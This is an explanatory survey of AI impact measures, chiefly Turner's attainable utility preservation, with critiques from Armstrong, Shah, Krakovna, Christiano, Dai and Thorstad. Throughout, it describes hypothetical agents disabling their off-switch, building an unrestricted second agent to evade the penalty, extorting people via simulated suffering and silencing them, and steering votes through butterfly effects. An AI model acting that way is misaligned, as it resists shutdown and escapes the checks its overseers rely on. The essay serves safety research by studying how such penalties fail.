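A sufficiently clever agent could get around an auxiliary goal. Suppose the goal is to stay switched on, a reasonable stand-in for power. The agent could build a machine that limits it to its original chance of surviving whenever it tries to maximise its survival. Its measured ability to survive would then stay the same however much power it gained for its actual task.

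For very capable systems, Turner therefore proposed in 2020 to use the task itself as the auxiliary goal. An agent wants power so that it can do better at its task, and it can't become more able to do the task without becoming more able to do the task. The designer also knows this goal, having written it. After several adjustments, the penalty is

λ × max(0, V(after acting) − V(after doing nothing)) / (V*(s) − Q(s, nothing))

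Each V in the numerator is the expected attainable utility of the task from the next state on. It leaves out immediate reward, so the agent is not penalized for each paperclip it makes, only for becoming better placed to make more. Decreases in V are no longer penalized, because an agent should be free to perform below its best. The denominator is what the agent gives up by doing nothing now, and it keeps the penalty from becoming negligible when the differences in V are tiny. In the Correction level, the agent using one-step AUP disabled the off-switch whenever λ was 1 or less, while the agent using the new version did so only when λ was 0.125 or less.

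One critic pointed out that this was the only level on which anyone had tested the new penalty, and that the penalty can't prevent ordinary side effects even in principle, since a robot that breaks a vase is usually just as good at making paperclips as before. Armstrong found that the agent could also build a second agent that pursues the task at full strength and restrains the first, so that it no longer matters whether the first acts or does nothing. The first agent can then do nothing and incur no penalty while the second acts without restriction. More generally, an agent that can restrict its own future actions can change its measured attainable utility. Turner largely agreed, but thought a better design might still fix this, as had happened with earlier objections.

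The designer also has to choose λ. Turner suggested starting with a large value and lowering it until the agent does something useful. This is safe if every catastrophic plan incurs a much larger penalty, perhaps ten times larger, than some plan that is good enough to use. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* starts from the original AUP and keeps its description of impact as a change in attainable utility. But it finds that AUP has no principled way to choose λ for a given safety target and no guarantee about how often the agent will miss that target. It also lists as a limitation that AUP requires computing optimal values for every auxiliary goal.

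### Measuring the human's power instead

AUP tracks the machine's abilities, but a designer could also try to measure people's. *Be Considerate* (2021) describes an earlier proposal to reward an AI according to an estimate of the human's empowerment. Empowerment measures how much information an agent's actions can carry about what the agent will observe later, so it is high when different actions reliably lead to different results. In experiments that Turner and colleagues cite, agents became adversarial when they minimised a human player's empowerment and helpful when they maximised it.

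This approach still aims to protect people's ability to bring things about, but it replaces Turner's average over goals with a measure of control that doesn't depend on goals. Turner and colleagues objected that empowerment depends too much on how one encodes the available actions. An AI that tracks human power also needs a list of people's possible actions, which Turner considers hard to specify.

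### Turner's credences and later doubts

*Reframing Impact* (2020) ends with a list of Turner's probabilities, including the 95% for his account of how people feel impacted. He gave 25% to the existence of a simple closed-form solution to catastrophe avoidance, setting aside whether training would give an AI the goal its designers wrote down. He gave 70% to the catastrophic convergence conjecture. Assuming the conjecture, he was 85% confident that an agent that really was penalised for gaining power, whatever the formula, would not cause a catastrophe. Multiplying these two gives about 60% for the conjecture being true and the penalty working, far above the 25% for a formula. Turner doubted there was such a formula because it is extremely hard to specify a reward function perfectly. He was more hopeful about systems less capable than humans, giving 65% to some version of AUP solving side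 effects for a very wide range of real tasks.

By the 2021 AXRP interview, he was less excited about using impact measures on advanced AI. He said that even with perfect control over how much impact to allow, competing firms would each be tempted to allow a little more. He had also come to doubt objective maximisation, in which an AI ranks all the outcomes it could bring about by a single rule and picks the best. He thought very few rules would select an outcome that isn't catastrophic, and he leaned towards thinking there was no clean way to stop power-seeking within that framework.

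In May 2023 Turner added a note to his post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected that the post treats reward as the agent's goal. In his later view, reward is a signal that changes an AI during training, much as a learning rate does, and the trained system need not want reward. He put a similar warning on his posts about AUP. If he is right, subtracting a penalty from the reward doesn't give an AI the goal of having little impact, though it may still train more careful behaviour, as it did in SafeLife. The account of why people find things impactful concerns what people want, so it doesn't depend on how training works.

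## The view that no single, value-free notion of impact exists

On Turner's account, how big a deal something is depends on what people want, yet AUP has to work without anyone telling the machine what they want. Shah doubts that any measure can do this well. He wants a measure to be objective (independent of human values), safe (it prevents every catastrophe) and useful (the AI can still do worthwhile things), but he expects the first two to conflict with the third. A measure could conceivably have any two of these properties. A ban on all action, like Shah's constant penalty, is objective and safe. Having no penalty is objective and useful. A penalty based on complete knowledge of human values would be safe and useful, but anyone who could write it would have little need for an impact measure.

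### Catastrophes that leave power intact

In the comments under Turner's 2018 list, Shah imagines a world where people care enormously about being better than machines at games. AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the best human players of the board game Go in 2016, would be a catastrophe there. Its moves and computers would be the same as in our world, so a measure that ignores human values should give it the same score in both. A score high enough to forbid AlphaGo would deprive us of a harmless program and probably a lot of other useful software, while a lower score would allow the catastrophe in Shah's world.

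Turner first answered that AlphaGo arguably has a minuscule objective impact. Shah said that was his point, since something with such a small objective impact would have been a disaster in the other world. Turner then asked for an example of such a disaster that could happen to us. He later added that a low-impact agent could beat us at Go and still leave us able to beat it, for instance by switching it off. That wouldn't help people who would be permanently ruined by a single defeat, but he thinks human goals are "simply not of this form". Shah agreed that his own example was a bit extreme.

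In *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, Turner argues more fully that our goals are not that delicate. If they were, learning that a certain thing had happened anywhere in the past would partly ruin the universe for us, which he finds unrealistic. One commenter found it quite realistic, given how much we regret the Holocaust even though the future can still be better. Another pointed out that an asteroid strike would end all torture, so even the standard example of an objective catastrophe isn't bad in every way that people care about. Turner can accept both points, because his argument requires only that people who keep their power can still build a good future. But this gives "catastrophe" a narrower meaning than usual.

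Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, gave an example of a goal that people plausibly do have, which is never to cause extreme suffering, even in a computer simulation. An AI might create such suffering to extort something. Doing so could take little physical effort and leave everyone else as able as before to get what they want.

Turner conceded that AUP does nothing about suffering inside the AI's own computations, because the formalism treats the agent's reasoning as separate from the world it affects. He was more hopeful about extortion. The penalty applies if the threat gains the agent power, or if people would switch the agent off on finding out, because that changes what the agent can achieve. Dai replied that the agent could extort some other group of people and force them to keep quiet. This is a better example than AlphaGo because it doesn't depend on people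 having strange values, and it shows that an AI might do something many of us would count among the worst things it could do while leaving human power almost unchanged.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, answered Turner's request for a terrible scenario with low objective impact. He expects that if things go badly, AI will make the world change faster and faster until people have little idea what is happening and have to rely on AI to get anything done. The world would then drift off course over months or years without any single dramatic act. But we also want AI to do very large things, such as designing and enforcing agreements about dangerous technology or improving our institutions. He asked in what sense the terrible outcomes involve more objective impact than the intended ones.

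Turner answered that a limit on each agent would cap how far that agent could push the world, which might slow things down. He added that a good measure would keep the combined effect of many agents within the sum of their individual allowances. This is a partial answer at best, since many small allowances can add up to a large change, and his conjecture is explicitly limited to a single AI and excludes risks from many people deploying similar systems. People who can no longer steer have lost power, so Turner's *concept* covers Christiano's scenario, but his formula may miss it because it scores one agent's actions one at a time, and no single action has to change much.

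Christiano described a situation in which low impact is what we need. In it, everybody could build an AI that transforms the world but has decided not to, and the remaining worry is that someone will build one by accident. He thought this situation was coherent but quite unlikely.

### Heat, butterflies and hurricanes

An impact measure also has to ignore a great deal of detail. Every machine gives off heat that moves the surrounding air, and because the atmosphere is chaotic, running the machine will change next year's weather. On AXRP in 2021, Filan raised this problem with Victoria Krakovna, the DeepMind researcher who led the work on relative reachability. A butterfly flapping its wings may change all of next year's weather, which probably shouldn't count as a side effect, whereas an AI that deliberately steers a hurricane into an important city has surely caused one. Filan asked how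 the two differ, except that we care about one and not the other. The hurricane case has some plausibility, since in computer models of the atmosphere small, well-timed disturbances can shift a storm's track days later.

Krakovna saw problems whether or not an impact measure penalises butterfly effects. If it ignores them, the agent has a reason to use them to get what it wants. It might give Charlie apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast because this will, through a long chain of events, change how Charlie votes. If the measure penalises butterfly effects, she expected other weird incentives. Requiring the agent to act in ways people can understand might prevent such schemes, but she wasn't sure, and she said that nobody had a good definition of butterfly effects.

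She also thinks a measure probably can't be both value-agnostic and useful. Armstrong's example is a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Perhaps nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but people do mind if it is some special kind.

Krakovna thinks an impact measure has to use terms that matter to people. Nobody can return every air molecule to its old position, so a measure of reachability that tracked molecules would count every past state as unreachable. She would use the coarsest description of the world that still captures the differences people care about. It would distinguish green vases from red ones if somebody prefers green, and leave out the molecules. In a discussion with Turner and Shah, she concluded that AUP and a version of relative reachability give the same scores under all suitable descriptions only if they are defined over this coarsest one. Finding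 that description requires knowing what people care about.

Turner thinks it is a mistake to look for the relevant effects at all. He argued in 2018 that discrete "effects" are part of our picture of the world, and that there is very unlikely to be a value-agnostic way of detecting them that works across environments. AUP doesn't have to detect them because it needs only a model that predicts what the agent will observe, which can be used to work out how well the agent could achieve various goals.

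Suppose you can either permanently paint part of a wall yellow or ravage the environment around you. Turner thinks relative reachability would score the paint as the bigger impact, because every state with an unpainted wall becomes unreachable. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) sensibly scores the ravaging as bigger, even for a robot with arbitrary goals about the colours its camera sees, because the robot can look at another part of the room. Shah agreed that AUP would penalise the paint less, but pointed out that relative reachability gets much the same benefit if one describes the world by a few features instead of by complete states.

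### One room or four

Auxiliary goals have to be defined in terms of something, such as camera pixels, objects or molecules. Filan noted on AXRP that measures based on future tasks depend on which tasks one considers, and he called this a "generalized state representation". On this view, choosing a distribution over goals is another way of choosing how to describe the world.

A small calculation shows how much can depend on it. Suppose an agent can reach one end state from position A and three from position B. If rewards are independent and between 0 and 1, power over k end states is k/(k + 1), as before, so it is 1/2 at A and 3/4 at B.

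Now suppose A's end state is a room with a lamp and a door. If we also record whether the agent leaves the lamp on or off and the door open or shut, the room is the same but its one end state becomes four. If each of the four has an independent reward, A's power is 4/5. Moving from B to A lowers the agent's power by 1/4 under the first description but raises it by 1/20 under the second.

Turner's approach handles the air molecules. If the agent can't control which of the four states it ends up in, it gets the average of the four rewards instead of the best one, and A's power stays at 1/2. The approach has trouble with differences that the agent can control and that may or may not matter.

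Whether the differences between the four versions of the room matter depends on the goals. If every goal gives all four versions the same reward, A's power is again 1/2. If a share p of the goals distinguishes between them, A's power is 1/2 + 3p/10, which exceeds 3/4 only if p is more than 5/6. Calculating A's power therefore requires knowing what share of the goals depend on the lamps and doors, and a list of states and actions doesn't include that.

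Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses the same weakness against Turner's theorems. In his example, an agent can enter one of two rooms, each with a few states to move between, or shut down for good. Turner's results imply that most goals, as measured by counting shuffled rewards, favour the rooms over shutdown. Thorstad then replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, and where it does only harmless internal things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough to contain a copy of the options in either room, the same theorem implies that most goals favour going there.

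Thorstad thinks Turner must either accept this, in which case designers can make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, or say that a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all very similar. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to the second answer, but accepting it means no longer counting states in the way the theorem requires.

Thorstad is criticizing the argument that AI will seek power and doesn't discuss impact measures, but a measure based on power seems to have the same problem. It would count entering Dreamland as a large gain unless someone first decided that all ways of counting sheep are equally good. Thorstad also objects that we learn little about a real agent by shuffling its values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he could not easily have had those values reversed. By the same reasoning, how much an event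 would set back most shuffled goals is weak evidence of how much people would lose from it.

One possible reply is that some descriptions are better than others for reasons unrelated to human values. AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022) discusses the natural abstraction hypothesis, roughly the idea that very different minds would settle on the same high-level concepts. If it is true, humans and aliens might agree on when a room counts as being in the same state, but they could still disagree about whether the lamp in it matters.

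Krakovna drops the requirement that an impact measure be value-agnostic. She sees research on side effects as a minimal form of value alignment, since a general rule such as "have a low impact" may be easier to capture than everything people want. A measure could then use some information about human preferences, as long as it needs less than full value learning does. She isn't certain that this would be easier, but she expects a separate low-impact term to make the reward easier for designers to interpret. A measure that depends on human preferences would provide less of the insurance that Turner wanted in 2018.

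### Intuitions that pull apart

People with the same values and the same description of the world can still disagree about whether impact depends on everything an agent does or only on the final outcome. In the comments under Turner's list, one reader imagined an AI that turns the world into diamond mines, notices that there are no humans left, and puts them back. The reader thought the plan terrible, but said that once the mines exist, restoring the humans is the low-impact choice. Turner replied that impact accumulates over all the agent's actions, so a clean-up at the end can't make such a plan low-impact.

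Undoing an effect can also be harmful. Some researchers worry about an agent that cures people of cancer and then kills them at the time the cancer would have. Krakovna used to think that an agent should never offset its own effects, but changed her mind. If a robot opens the front door to go shopping, we want it to shut the door behind it. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (published under the name Vika, 2020), she argues that offsetting an effect is bad if the effect was part of the task and good otherwise. She would use the task's reward to make this distinction. A robot that rescues a vase from a conveyor belt has no reason to put it back if it earns a reward for every moment the vase is intact, and not just once for the rescue.

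Filan doubted that this would work for ambitious tasks. The point of curing cancer is that people live longer and do things with the extra years, and putting all of that into a reward seems really hard. Krakovna agreed that it would be.

The choice of baseline raises similar conflicts. Each of the usual three gives the wrong answer in some simple case.

| Baseline | The action's result is compared with | What can go wrong |
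|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent started | The agent takes sushi off a conveyor belt so that a person can't eat it |
| Inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had never acted | The agent rescues a vase, then puts it back where it will break |
| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had skipped its latest action | The agent leaves the front door open |

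*Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* compares relative reachability and AUP, and finds that both have the sushi problem when the baseline is the starting state. The problem therefore comes from the baseline and has little to do with how one measures the difference.

Stepwise inaction, the baseline in AUP, was the favourite for a while. Vika shows its flaw with the example of a car on a straight road, where a pedestrian is crossing further along at a red light. Once the agent accelerates, the car keeps its speed unless the agent acts. The agent incurs a penalty for accelerating, because doing nothing from then on would kill the pedestrian. But this penalty is the same whether or not the agent later stops at the light. Once the car is moving, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by braking and may even incur a further penalty for it.

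Comparing with the inaction baseline, a world in which the agent never acted, would make the agent stop, but this baseline becomes less relevant the longer the agent has been running. Another suggestion was to compare with the present state, an idea Turner often returns to. But an agent that could avoid being switched off would then incur a heavy penalty for letting people switch it off. Krakovna thinks there may be no elegant baseline.

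A commenter, Adam Shimi, wondered whether the baseline should depend on whether the default outcome is good, since letting a pedestrian die seems different from letting one live. Krakovna replied that a baseline describes what happens by default, not what *should* happen, because specifying that usually takes human input. Turner's account of felt impact avoids the problem by comparing our prospects with what they seemed to be before we heard the news. But a rule for scoring actions needs some view of what would have happened otherwise, and people's intuitions about that are hard to separate from those about blame.

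Researchers also want impact measures for different things. When Turner said that temporary harms were not the main concern, Dai objected that people usually describe impact measures as a way to avoid bad side effects, and that temporary harms are bad side effects. Filan thought that if AUP isn't about effects on the world, it shouldn't be called an impact measure, and he suggested the name "optimisation regularisation". Turner answered that AUP is meant to limit the agent's impact on *us*, which he considered a normal use of the word.

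In a comment on Vika's post, Turner distinguished stopping catastrophic power-seeking from preventing undesirable side effects, such as running over ten cats instead of two pigeons. He thinks a clean solution to power-seeking, if there is one, won't need information about what things are or how much people value them, but a full solution to side effects will, because a machine that sees cats and pigeons only as obstacles can't work out which we would rather save. Koen Holtman, another researcher in the discussion, thought even stopping catastrophic power-seeking requires a richer model than Turner's, with at least two players, because power-seeking becomes catastrophic when agents with different goals meet.

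Turner's two aims rank events differently. Brief, extreme suffering that changes nobody's power is negligible for his first aim and terrible for his second. This is a reason to doubt that one concept of impact serves both aims. Having several uses doesn't by itself divide a concept. We weigh parcels and flour for different reasons, but weight is still one concept because scales put them in the same order whatever the purpose.

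Some evidence counts against this view. Krakovna said on AXRP that she would be surprised if the best possible impact measure did not involve a change in the available options, and that she was more confident of this than of anything about baselines. In later work she started from a different question, why side effects matter at all, and answered that we may want to do other things in the same environment afterwards. After she added the condition that an agent with no task should do nothing, the resulting measure was equivalent to relative reachability in environments without randomness. She found this reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than an independent discovery would be, because she was partly trying to find a better foundation for the existing measures.
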